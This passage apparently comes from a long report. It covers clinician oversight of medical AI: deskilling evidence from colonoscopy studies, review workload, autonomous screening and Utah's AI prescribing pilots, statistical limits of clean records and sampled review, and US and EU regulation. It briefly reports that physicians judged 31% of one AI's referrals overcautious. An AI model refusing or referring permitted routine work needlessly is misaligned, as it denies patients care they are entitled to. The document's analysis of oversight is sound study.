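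Researchers could get an answer for a narrow task much sooner. For the software that adjusts the dose of lisinopril, they could compare AI alone with a clinician using the same software by measuring every patient's blood pressure after six months. About 400 patients in each group would give the trial an 80% chance of ruling out an average blood pressure 3 mm Hg higher with AI alone, assuming that the readings have a standard deviation of 15 mm Hg and that the two arrangements work equally well. Blood pressure is only an intermediate measure, but its link with strokes is much better established than the link between a well-written note and recovery. The trial would be too small to detect a rare kidney injury, and it would not test whether the AI could work out that a patient needed to stop taking ibuprofen.

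## Whether clinicians can keep the skill and time that oversight needs

The clinicians in these trials had mostly learned medicine before language models existed. Their catch rates may not hold for clinicians who have worked with AI every day for ten years, or who trained with it from the start. A radiologist generally has to be able to read a scan herself to tell that an AI has misread it, and she keeps that ability by reading scans. If the AI reads most of them for her, she may gradually lose the skill her review depends on.

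In a 2026 survey of American health workers, 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI (Lenharo, 2026, *Is AI ruining our skills?*). The best direct evidence on skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspected growths on the live picture. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of procedures in which they find at least one adenoma, and patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

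### Colonoscopy before and after AI

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. It compares 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the software was introduced with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

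Their unaided detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patient differences such as age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower.

The study compared results before and after AI was introduced, with no comparison group of centres without AI, so it can't separate the effect of AI from other changes in those months. One large change came on 1 January 2022, when Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme. The centres used the spare capacity for patients on their waiting lists, and the number of diagnostic procedures, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, suggested in comments published by Science Media Centre España (2025) that this workload might explain the fall. But some of the extra procedures replaced screening, so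 the doctors' total workload may have risen much less. A change in the kind of patient seems at least as likely an explanation, and the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for 37% of patients.

The results of the procedures done with AI are also hard to explain by a simple loss of unaided skill. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of these procedures, down from 28.4% before they had AI. Either the later patients had fewer adenomas, or the doctors had begun to look less carefully even with the software on. Budzyń and colleagues favour an effect on the doctors. They add that randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI, because doctors in those trials had also been exposed to it before they did the unaided procedures.

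Nearly two-thirds of the fall came from five doctors who did about a quarter of the procedures. Their rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, the same as their colleagues' rate, so part of the fall may be the end of an unusually good few months. The number of advanced adenomas found per procedure did not change.

Three months also seems too short for someone with decades of experience to forget what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused without the software. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy with AI. If so, the doctors had stopped searching as hard, which is probably easier to reverse than the loss of a skill.

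### Later studies mostly disagree

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 procedures. Each worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted procedures that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a related but less well validated measure. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, studied a Japanese centre that had installed AI in half its endoscopy rooms and tracked detection in both sets of rooms for three years.

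| Study | Doctors | When they worked unaided | Unaided detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | 19 experienced | On days without AI, soon after its introduction | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues | 6 experienced | After the AI was removed | 28.3% before, 27.2% after |
| Pedersen and colleagues | 7 inexperienced | After the AI was removed | 31.9% before, 36.3% after |
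| Okumura and colleagues | 53 of mixed ability | In rooms without AI, over three years | No decline |

Neither change in Norway was statistically significant. Pedersen and colleagues propose that deskilling disappears once the AI is gone, which would reconcile their result with the Polish one. That would be little help to a hospital, since clinicians who oversee AI use it all the time. But the Japanese doctors also alternated between rooms with and without AI, as the Polish doctors did between days, and their unaided detection did not decline.

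None of this rules out deskilling. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the confidence interval runs from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two. AI had not improved their detection, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill. In Japan, ordinary learning over three years could have hidden a loss of skill. Detection rates can also miss differences in the most important findings. Henry and East (2026) pointed out in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* that the Japanese doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often in the rooms without AI. Okumura's *Reply to Henry and East* attributes the difference to small numbers and unmeasured differences between patients.

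Lasting deskilling from AI in colonoscopy is therefore unproven, and the Polish result looks more like a warning of it than an estimate of its size. All three studies are about spotting something on a screen. A doctor's ability to work out why a patient's blood pressure is still high could fade faster, more slowly or not at all.

### Never-skilling

A doctor who has lost a skill may recover it with practice. Never-skilling is the failure to develop a skill at all, because AI did the thinking through which a trainee would have learned it. According to *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, Berzin and Topol introduced the term together with "mis-skilling", which means learning an AI's errors as facts. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* gives the example of a trainee planning the repair of a complex fracture. If software immediately supplies the fracture's classification and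 repair options, the trainee may become good at verifying answers without learning to produce them.

The argument is plausible, but there is little evidence for it in medicine. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* reports that researchers who developed the idea for medical education acknowledge there is no direct evidence from medical training. They rely on learning theory and early studies outside medicine.

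The nearest thing to a direct test, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), points the other way. It compared three doctors who had learned colonoscopy with AI and three who had learned without it. In the first 1,000 colonoscopies that each doctor then did without AI, the AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5% of patients and the others in 30.3%. The AI-trained doctors also spent about a minute longer inspecting the bowel, perhaps because frequent alerts had taught them to look closely. But with three doctors in each group, individual talent could easily explain the five-point gap, since the paper cites detection rates among trainees that range from 14% to 36%.

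He, Li and colleagues (2025) ran a field experiment on lung cancer diagnosis with 336 medical students. Training with AI improved the students' diagnoses, which suggests that AI can teach diagnostic skill as well as substitute for it. Having AI available during the task also improved diagnoses, and students who had both did best.

AI can also mislead beginners. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, randomly assigned 111 medical students to correct AI explanations, misleading ones or none. The misleading explanations lowered accuracy, while the correct ones did not significantly improve it. Being misled this way is the first step towards mis-skilling, although the experiment doesn't show that students went on believing the errors. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee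 and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, which pooled five randomised trials, calls the effect of AI training on later unaided work the priority question for research.

### A thousand decisions a day

Even a clinician who keeps her skill needs time to use it. Suppose a hospital's AI makes 1,000 decisions a day and a clinician has to review each one. At five minutes each, the reviews take about 83 hours, the full working day of ten or eleven people. At 30 seconds each, they take just over eight hours, so one person working without breaks could nearly finish them in a day's shift.

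In 30 seconds she can read a proposal for lisinopril and check it against the summary beside it. She can't search the record for what is missing or telephone the patient to ask about painkillers, so she has little chance of reaching an independent judgement. The physicians in Pakistan had twelve and a half minutes per case, which would come to 208 hours for 1,000 decisions, and flawed advice still misled them.

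A hospital has a financial reason to prefer quick reviews. Suppose that ten of the 1,000 decisions are wrong, and that five-minute reviews catch four of them while 30-second reviews catch one. These catch rates are invented. The slow reviews then take about 21 hours for each error caught and the quick ones about 8, but the quick ones miss nine of the ten errors. Quick reviews also give clinicians almost no practice at making the decisions themselves, so the shortage of time makes the loss of skill more likely.

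Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Automation complacency* that software no longer supports a decision if nobody could assess the basis of its recommendation within a reasonable clinical time. They call this "decision substitution", however the vendor labels the product. By that standard, a product that supports decisions in a quiet clinic could replace them in a busy one.

The arithmetic also holds only if the thousandth review is as careful as the first. In 1,700 colonoscopies at a Montreal hospital, doctors with AI found adenomas in 49.9% of their first three procedures of the day but 39.9% of later ones, according to *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection*. Without AI, the rate stayed at about 40% all day. Ordinary tiredness should have affected both groups, so the repeated alerts may have worn the doctors down. Checking only a sample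 of decisions would save hours and attention but would leave most decisions unreviewed.

### Ways of keeping the skill

Hospitals have begun to safeguard their physicians' skills (Diaz, 2026, *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma*). The most common proposal is regular practice without AI. Simar Bajaj, a medical student, and Joseph Sakran, a trauma surgeon, want trainees to work through some cases entirely alone, much as American regulators advise pilots to switch off the autopilot and fly by hand. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *专家警示医学生过度依赖AI* (2026), describes their article. In a response to the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) also recommend such practice for qualified doctors, in routine work or simulation.

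The colonoscopy studies are an accidental test of this remedy, because the Polish doctors were already doing almost half their procedures without AI. If AI did cause the fall in their detection rate, that much unaided work was not enough to prevent it. The Japanese doctors, who also worked both with and without AI, kept their skill. Unaided practice may also be worse for patients, a risk that simulation would avoid. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised adenoma detection by 8.1 percentage points, although many observational studies have found no benefit.

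Another proposal is that clinicians form their own view before they see the AI's. Ferreira, Menezes and colleagues, in *Medicine Beyond Machines*, advise doctors to delay consulting the AI, and *Augmentation or erosion* describes well-judged reliance in similar terms. Every case would then give clinicians practice in judging for themselves. But the evidence on whose opinion should come first is about the accuracy of the decision at hand. In Everett and colleagues' study, physicians did slightly better when they saw the AI's analysis first. A hospital that adopted this approach would have to give up 30-second reviews, and might have to accept somewhat worse decisions now, to keep doctors who can still check the AI in ten years.

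Periodic testing would at least reveal a loss of skill. *AI In Dental Education* argues that students shouldn't progress until they can perform without AI, and van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to audit performance with and without it separately. For qualified doctors, routine results would reveal a decline slowly. An 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4% in one doctor's adenoma detection rate would require about 825 unaided colonoscopies before the fall and as many after it. The Polish doctors averaged 42 each in the first period. Testing doctors on recorded cases with known answers would reveal a decline much sooner, though a doctor who knows she is being tested will probably look harder than usual.

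For trainees, *Flight rules for clinical AI* suggests restricting AI until they have basic clinical competence. This would protect against never-skilling, but results from Orzeszko and colleagues and from He and colleagues suggest that it could also deprive beginners of a useful teaching tool. A compromise is to let trainees use AI while a supervisor makes them reason aloud. Medical Brief's *AI threat of 'de-skilling' for medical trainees* describes one such framework, DEFT-AI, which takes the trainee through diagnosis, evidence, feedback and teaching, and ends with a recommendation on using AI.

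### Skills that medicine can let go

Some doctors think medicine should let certain skills lapse. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and executive at the MetroHealth System in Ohio, once worried that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. He told Tanner (2026, *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*) that fifteen or twenty years later they no longer need that skill, because newer techniques can deal with many of those complications. Van de Sande and colleagues make a similar case for what they call skill reallocation. A doctor whose software reliably spots polyps can concentrate more on exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding what to do next. They consider this unsafe only if the institution fails to preserve the abilities it needs when the software is missing, degraded or misleading.

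The last of those conditions is the hardest to meet. When the software is unavailable, everyone knows, and the hospital can postpone the procedure or call someone who has kept the skill. But somebody has to notice when the software is misleading. A doctor who can't recognise a flat adenoma won't know that the software has missed one, whereas a surgeon who has never opened an abdomen can still see that a patient is bleeding.

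A clinic could safely let its doctors forget how to calculate a dose if the software's arithmetic is reliable and a pharmacist's system checks it independently. But if they lose the skill of asking why a patient's blood pressure is high, the clinic can't rely on them to notice when ibuprofen is the cause. Once a tool is reliable enough for clinicians to give up the underlying skill, the hospital needs a safeguard other than their approval.

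## Where the clinician's approval has already been removed

A few medical systems already rely on safeguards other than a clinician's approval, and the oldest has done so in the United States since 2018. Utah's prescription renewal pilot is better known than any of them, but a physician still approved every renewal seven months after its launch.

### Eyes, chest X-rays and insulin

Diabetes can damage the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy. Early treatment can save a patient's sight, but many people with diabetes miss their regular eye examinations. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first system to screen for retinopathy without a clinician interpreting the images. A staff member at an ordinary clinic photographs both eyes, and the software may decide only whether the patient has more than mild retinopathy. If so, she goes to an eye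 specialist, and otherwise she comes back in a year. In the trial behind the authorisation, which enrolled 900 people, the software detected about 87% of patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared about 91% of the rest.

The system is now sold as LumineticsCore, and the FDA has cleared competitors, including EyeArt and AEYE-DS. LumineticsCore's maker, Digital Diagnostics, has said it accepts liability for the software's performance when clinics use it as intended. The software does not screen for other eye diseases, so a patient with a negative result may still have glaucoma.

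ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received European certification in 2022. It may issue a final report on a chest X-ray only if it classifies the image as normal with high confidence, and every other image goes to a radiologist. Plesner and colleagues tested it on X-rays from 1,529 Danish patients in 2023. It referred 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal images to a radiologist, a sensitivity of 99.1%, while the radiologists' original reports had identified about 72% of them. But it cleared only 120 of the 429 normal images, so it would have correctly removed about 8% of the radiologists' work. It would also have reported ten abnormal images as normal, or one in 13 of all the images it cleared. As the manufacturer, Oxipit is responsible for the device's performance, but certification doesn't settle whether the company or the hospital would compensate a patient whose tumour the device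 missed.

The third system adjusted insulin doses for people with type 2 diabetes. Many start on a low daily dose and have to raise it gradually, which can take months if each change requires an appointment. In a trial that Nayak and colleagues published in 2023, 16 patients reported their blood sugar to a smart speaker at home, and the software told them what dose to take under a protocol that their clinician had prescribed. Another 16 had usual care. The first group reached the optimal dose in a median of 15 days. Most of the second group had not reached it when the trial ended after 56 days.

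The software could change the dose only within the protocol, and it referred dangerously high or low readings to people. The clinician who prescribed the insulin and the protocol remained responsible for both. The trial was much too small to measure rare harms such as severe low blood sugar. It also didn't show that the software judged doses better than a clinician would have. A nurse who called every patient daily and followed the same protocol might have done as well, although few clinics could afford one.

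### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend state rules for a company while it tests a product. Its agreement with Doctronic, which runs an AI health assistant, covers renewing prescriptions that a licensed clinician has written. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that 191 drugs are permitted. They include amlodipine, lisinopril, apixaban and ibuprofen.

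The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) describes each step of a prescription renewal. The patient proves her identity and photographs the pill bottle or its label. The software checks a national prescription network for a more recent prescription. The patient then answers questions about whether the drug is working and about side effects, allergies, recent tests, and other drugs and supplements. If the answers fit the guidelines, the software renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance. It must refer a case to a physician if the information conflicts, the case is complex or the answers raise a safety concern. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician.

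If the woman with high blood pressure asked for more amlodipine, the software should record that her readings were still 158/94 and refer her. Whether it also recorded the ibuprofen would depend on her answer to the question about other drugs.

Under the agreement, patients keep their right to sue Doctronic, but the state's licensing division has agreed not to enforce its rules on unlicensed practice against the company for these renewals. The division also won't enforce its conduct rules against a clinician who is only the named prescriber and never deals with the patient, so it won't discipline that clinician for relying on the AI. Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, says in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts haven't yet settled whether the company would be as responsible as a prescribing doctor. Doctronic says it has malpractice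 insurance for its AI.

Physicians' approval is due to end in stages. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a physician reviews each renewal afterwards. After that, physicians check 5–10% of renewals each month. Fierce Healthcare instead reports that the company would check only 10% of cases in the second stage.

In May 2026, when the pilot was still in its first stage, the state published results from the first five months. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28%. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, before approving the other 9%. They considered 31% of the referrals overcautious.

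A second physician reviewed the disputed renewals, and Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one of the two physicians approved 97% of all recommended renewals. This measure is generous because a second opinion could only raise the figure. But the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the state's medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. Some of the 9% may therefore be ordinary differences of opinion between doctors.

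The reviewers worked with Doctronic and judged each renewal on the information its AI had gathered. If the AI had failed to ask an important question, they could have approved the renewal based on the same incomplete information. The state has since commissioned an independent evaluation.

About three months after the launch, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The company rated the risk in the disputed cases as minor to moderate at most. Outside testers who deliberately attacked the system found weaknesses, and the office had no robust evidence of benefit yet. Because physicians were approving every prescription, the lack of reported serious incidents can't show how the AI would have performed alone.

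### Psychiatric drugs and acne

Utah has a second renewal pilot, with Legion Health, for some psychiatric drugs. The Utah Department of Commerce justifies it by citing a shortage of care that affects up to 500,000 residents. According to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*, the AI must refer anyone with signs of suicidal thoughts or mania, worsening symptoms, severe side effects or pregnancy-related changes. Urgent cases should reach a clinician's queue within "24 business hours". If a business day has eight hours, that is three working days, a long wait for someone thinking of suicide. The agreement does not waive liability for harm.

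Legion also has to meet a numerical standard. Clinicians must agree with the AI on more than 98% of the first 250 requests before they stop approving renewals in advance, and on 99% of the next 1,000 before they move to sampling. Doctronic's agreement lists how often physicians agree with the AI among its measures but sets no minimum. Doctronic's 91%, and even the more generous 97%, would fall below both of Legion's thresholds.

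The pilot with Nolla Health, which began on 5 October 2026, goes further because the AI chooses a patient's first prescription. Adults in Utah pay $4.99 for a subscription, answer questions about their health and upload photographs of their face. For mild or moderate acne, the AI may select a cream or another topical treatment from approved pathways. It must refer patients to a clinician if they need oral drugs, and patients who don't improve also go to a clinician, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*.

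*Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes a pilot in which a physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. For roughly the next 500, the AI prescribes alone and a physician reviews its decisions daily. After that, physicians check a sample every week. The *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026) bars Nolla from using its terms of service to escape liability for medical harm.

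The only performance figures so far come from the company. Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in real cases, and its chief medical adviser told KSL that it had tested over 10,000 cases before the launch. The weekly check-ins could show whether patients' skin improved, which the agreement rate doesn't measure.

### What physicians object to

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot immediately. They said they had learned of the agreement only after the system was in use, although officials had signed it the previous October. They also argued that renewing a prescription is a medical decision, because someone has to consider the dose, look for side effects and new interactions, and check that the drug still works. Without that review, they said, a patient may stay on outdated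 treatment for months or years.

The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that the AI has to make those same checks and that a physician was reviewing every renewal anyway. The second point applies only to the first stage of the pilot, and the board was mainly worried about the later stages.

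The first point is harder to judge, because it depends on how carefully clinicians renew prescriptions now. Doctronic claims in its proposal that they often renew them without contacting the patient. If a busy clinic renews amlodipine after a glance at a list, the AI's questions may be more thorough. But the clinic may also have a record of the patient's kidney function, which the patient may not be able to recall when the AI asks. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether to make access to such records a condition of the pilot. The state later told the board that it had strengthened the requirements on records and removed one drug from the pilot's list. The planned measures don't compare the pilot's patients with those who renew in the usual way, so the pilot may never show which method is safer.

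Other doctors disagree about how much the pilot matters. In Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), the Utah Academy of Family Physicians objects that human involvement is still necessary, whereas N. Lance Downing, a physician at Stanford, sees no major danger or technical achievement. Mello, who analysed the pilot in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), is more concerned about later "scope creep", in which a company substantially changes an accepted system without facing the same scrutiny again.

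Both companies already plan to expand. Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that they could adjust the system to approve more renewals and hoped to add injectable drugs. Nolla would like to treat patients as young as 13 and is exploring birth control. The state has asked the medical board to help assess about 40 further proposals. The state also included board members in developing the Nolla pilot, so physicians are at least being consulted earlier.

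### How much a clean record proves

In all three pilots, a run of good cases is a reason to reduce supervision. Suppose the AI makes a serious error in each case with probability *p*, independently of the other cases. The chance of no serious error in *n* cases is then (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest error rate that is still plausible after *n* cases without a serious error (the upper 95% bound), which is approximately 3/*n*.

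If no serious errors occur in 100 cases, the true rate of serious errors could therefore still be as high as 3%. After 500 cases without one, it could still be as high as 0.6%. Lowering this bound to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 cases without a serious error. The table applies the rule to the Utah pilots, counting each patient or request as one case and assuming that no serious error occurs.

| Pilot | Cases approved in advance | Bound when advance approval ends | Cases reviewed afterwards | Bound when full review ends |
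|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | 250 | 1.2% | 1,000 | 0.24% |
| Legion Health | 250 | 1.2% | 1,000 | 0.24% |
| Nolla Health | 100 | 3% | About 500 | 0.5% |

The true error rates may be far lower, but the pilots can't show this before the supervision loosens. The bound also matters more for some drugs. Most mistakes with an acne cream will irritate the skin, and the patient can stop using it. A mistaken renewal of apixaban could contribute to a fatal bleed, and if 1.2% of renewals contained an error that serious, the system would be unacceptable.

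These bounds assume that the reviewing physician recognises every serious error. If she catches only a third, roughly the catch rate in the study of CORA, each bound triples, and Nolla's first 100 patients would be compatible with a serious-error rate as high as 9%. The bounds also assume that later cases resemble earlier ones. If Doctronic adjusts its AI to refer fewer patients, the AI will begin to renew prescriptions in cases it used to refer, and the earlier record will provide little evidence about its error rate in those cases.

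Legion's pass marks have a similar weakness. The AI would pass the first stage with four disagreements in 250 requests (98.4% agreement), but its long-run disagreement rate could still be over 3.5%. The next 1,000 requests would probably reveal a rate that high, though only after the patients had received their drugs.

Once physicians review only a sample of decisions, most errors will go unreviewed. If a month's decisions include ten errors and physicians check a random 5%, the chance that the sample contains at least one error is 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 40%. A 10% sample raises this to 65%, and physicians would have to check about 26% of decisions to have a 95% chance. If the AI continued to make ten errors a month, checking 5% would give a 95% chance of including at least one error within six months, after the AI had made 60.

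A small sample can still help track how often a common error occurs. In the hospital with 1,000 AI decisions a day, checking 5% for five minutes each would take about four hours, instead of 83 hours for all of them. Physicians could use those four hours better by sampling more heavily among riskier cases, such as patients on apixaban or those taking many other drugs. But sampling can't stop individual errors the way approving each case can, so the system also needs patients and pharmacists who notice problems and can reach a clinician quickly.

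### From one task to general diagnosis

The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), which funds medical research for the US government, wants to extend autonomy to the management of cardiovascular disease. Its ADVOCATE programme aims to build AI agents that help with this task and a second AI system to supervise them. The programme is still developing this technology, and FDA authorisation is one of its goals. An agent that manages heart failure has to weigh several drugs against one another as the patient's kidney function, weight and blood pressure change. This is a much broader task than renewing a prescription, so it will be harder to specify in advance which changes the agent may make alone and who is responsible for them.

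The existing systems have an easier job because each has a short list of permitted actions and somewhere to send patients who don't fit. Most also produce a result that someone can check. An expert can reread the retinal photograph, and a glucose meter shows the next morning whether the insulin dose was right. Prescription renewals are the weakest case, because the Utah pilot has so far measured mainly whether physicians agree with the system.

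General diagnosis has none of these advantages to the same degree. A patient with a headache may have any of very many conditions. If the AI wrongly reassures her, she may go to another hospital a week later without anyone telling the developer. An AI can refer the cases it finds uncertain, but a confident mistake will not trigger a referral.

A record without misses is also much harder to obtain for rare diseases. To show with 95% confidence that an AI misses fewer than 10% of cases of one disease, researchers need about 30 cases without a miss. If one visit in 10,000 involves that disease, finding 30 cases will take around 300,000 visits, and those visits may include very few cases of the next disease they need to test. Researchers can speed this up by collecting known cases from hospital records, as many of the trials of AI alone did, but those records describe patients whose problem a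 doctor had already investigated.

Developers might instead extend autonomy one narrow task at a time, until the tasks together covered much of ordinary care. This approach probably suits many routine jobs, such as adjusting lisinopril within set limits. Somebody would still have to decide which task a patient needed. In most of the systems above, a clinician had already decided by diagnosing diabetes, ordering an X-ray or writing the first prescription. Nolla's patients decide for themselves. A woman with a red rash across her cheeks may have acne or lupus, and she has already chosen an acne service before the AI sees her photograph.

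## How law, liability and payment keep a clinician in charge

Utah had to suspend some of its rules before it could let software renew prescriptions. Similar rules still apply almost everywhere else. Few require a clinician to approve each AI proposal, but together they make it expensive or legally risky to leave the clinician out.

### The American exemption for advice a clinician can check

In the United States, software that helps to diagnose or treat disease usually counts as a medical device, so its maker may need the FDA's authorisation before selling it. Congress exempted some decision support software in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, as the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. To qualify, software has to meet four criteria:

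1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or advises a health professional, rather than a patient, on prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. Its maker intends the professional to be able to review the basis of its recommendations independently, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

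The FDA published its current, non-binding interpretation on 29 January 2026, and the consultancy Innolitics transcribed it in *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026). The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by describing in plain language what data the software needs, how they built the algorithm and how well it performed in validation. The output should also show the clinician any missing or unexpected data for the patient. A proposal for lisinopril with the note "no information on over-the-counter drugs" would follow this advice and might have prompted the doctor to ask about ibuprofen.

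The FDA reasons that software for urgent decisions can't meet the fourth criterion, because a hurried clinician has too little time to check the advice and is more prone to automation bias. A program that estimates a patient's long-term risk of a heart attack or stroke may therefore be exempt, while one that uses the same data to predict an event within 24 hours is a device.

But a clinician can be short of time even when the decision isn't urgent. A decision about a second blood pressure drug can wait for weeks, so the overnight software could qualify for the exemption even in a clinic that gives its doctors 30 seconds per proposal. The criterion depends on what the maker intends, and the FDA suggests that only some developers may need to test whether clinicians can use the information. W. Nicholson Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan, objected in *Comment on Chapters 1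 and 4* (2024) that the exemption, as described in the 2022 version of the guidance, relies on a professional with the time, training and inclination to evaluate a recommendation, while the person using the software may have none of these. Showing the basis of a recommendation doesn't ensure a good review either, since physicians using CORA usually gave up a correct answer when a cited passage seemed to support a wrong one.

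The 2022 guidance also required software to offer a list of options because, as Price explains, the FDA expected people to defer to a single recommendation. The FDA has since relaxed this requirement. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), it will not enforce device rules against software that gives one recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, but it has not defined "clinically appropriate". A patient who needs a second drug for high blood pressure could usually take any of several, so software that proposed only lisinopril might not qualify. The preference for lists was doubtful, since the radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment followed wrong advice most often when it came as a list.

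None of this prohibits autonomous AI, and the FDA has authorised autonomous software for diabetic eye screening. A developer can show the FDA that its product is safe and effective, or it can leave the checking to a clinician and avoid FDA review. Avoiding review is usually much cheaper, so the exemption gives companies a financial reason to keep a clinician in the decision, whether or not she catches many errors.

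### Europe requires oversight, but not approval

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that these people be able to stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely. A pharmacist who monitors the software that adjusts lisinopril, and who can reverse any change, could meet this description without approving any dose in advance.

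The Act is stricter about identifying people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, and generally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. European legislators could have required similar case-by-case approval in medicine, but they did not.

*Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the law for making the developer responsible for awareness of automation bias, although a product's design and the setting in which it is used also cause the bias. The paper also argues that the duty is hard to enforce. The trial of AI-trained physicians in Pakistan suggests that awareness may achieve little anyway. The Act also requires organisations that use high-risk AI to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but it sets no minimum time for a review.

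Article 14 does not yet apply to medical devices. An amending law postponed the rules for high-risk systems; it took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists medical devices among the products whose date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026, gives missing technical standards as one reason for the delay.

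The rules may change again before that date. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) describes a December 2025 proposal from the European Commission to make device law the main framework for medical AI. The Parliament's public health committee has approved a largely unchanged version, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. If the proposal becomes law, the duty of human oversight could apply to medical devices in a different form.

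### The thyroid nodule

Regulators decide whether a product may go on sale, and malpractice law then affects how clinicians use it. To win a malpractice case, a patient generally has to show that the clinician caused harm by falling below the standard of care, which is what a reasonably competent clinician would have done in the same situation. Following an AI system's advice is not in itself a defence, and rejecting it is not in itself negligent.

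Toro-Tobon and his colleagues show why this does little to reassure an endocrinologist whose AI tool has flagged a nodule she considers benign. She can act on the flag or overrule it, but she doesn't know which column of the table applies to her case.

| Her choice | The nodule is benign | The nodule is cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the flag and order a biopsy | The patient has a needless procedure, against the clinician's own judgement | The patient gets a timely diagnosis |
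| Override the flag | The patient avoids the biopsy, after the clinician has documented and justified her decision | The diagnosis comes late, and the record shows that the software warned her |

Either choice could lead to a complaint, but the outcome in the bottom right-hand cell is the most likely to end in court. Suppose a delayed diagnosis does 19 times as much harm as a needless biopsy. A biopsy is then in the patient's interest if the chance of cancer is above 1 in 20, or 5%. If fear of a lawsuit leads the clinician to weigh a delayed diagnosis twice as heavily, she will order a biopsy whenever the chance is above 1 in 39, or about 2.6%. Patients whose risk lies between the two figures will have a biopsy they would be better off without. These numbers are invented, but the direction of the effect is not in doubt. Liability of this kind discourages overrides in general, so the clinician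 will wrongly dismiss fewer correct warnings but also catch fewer false alarms.

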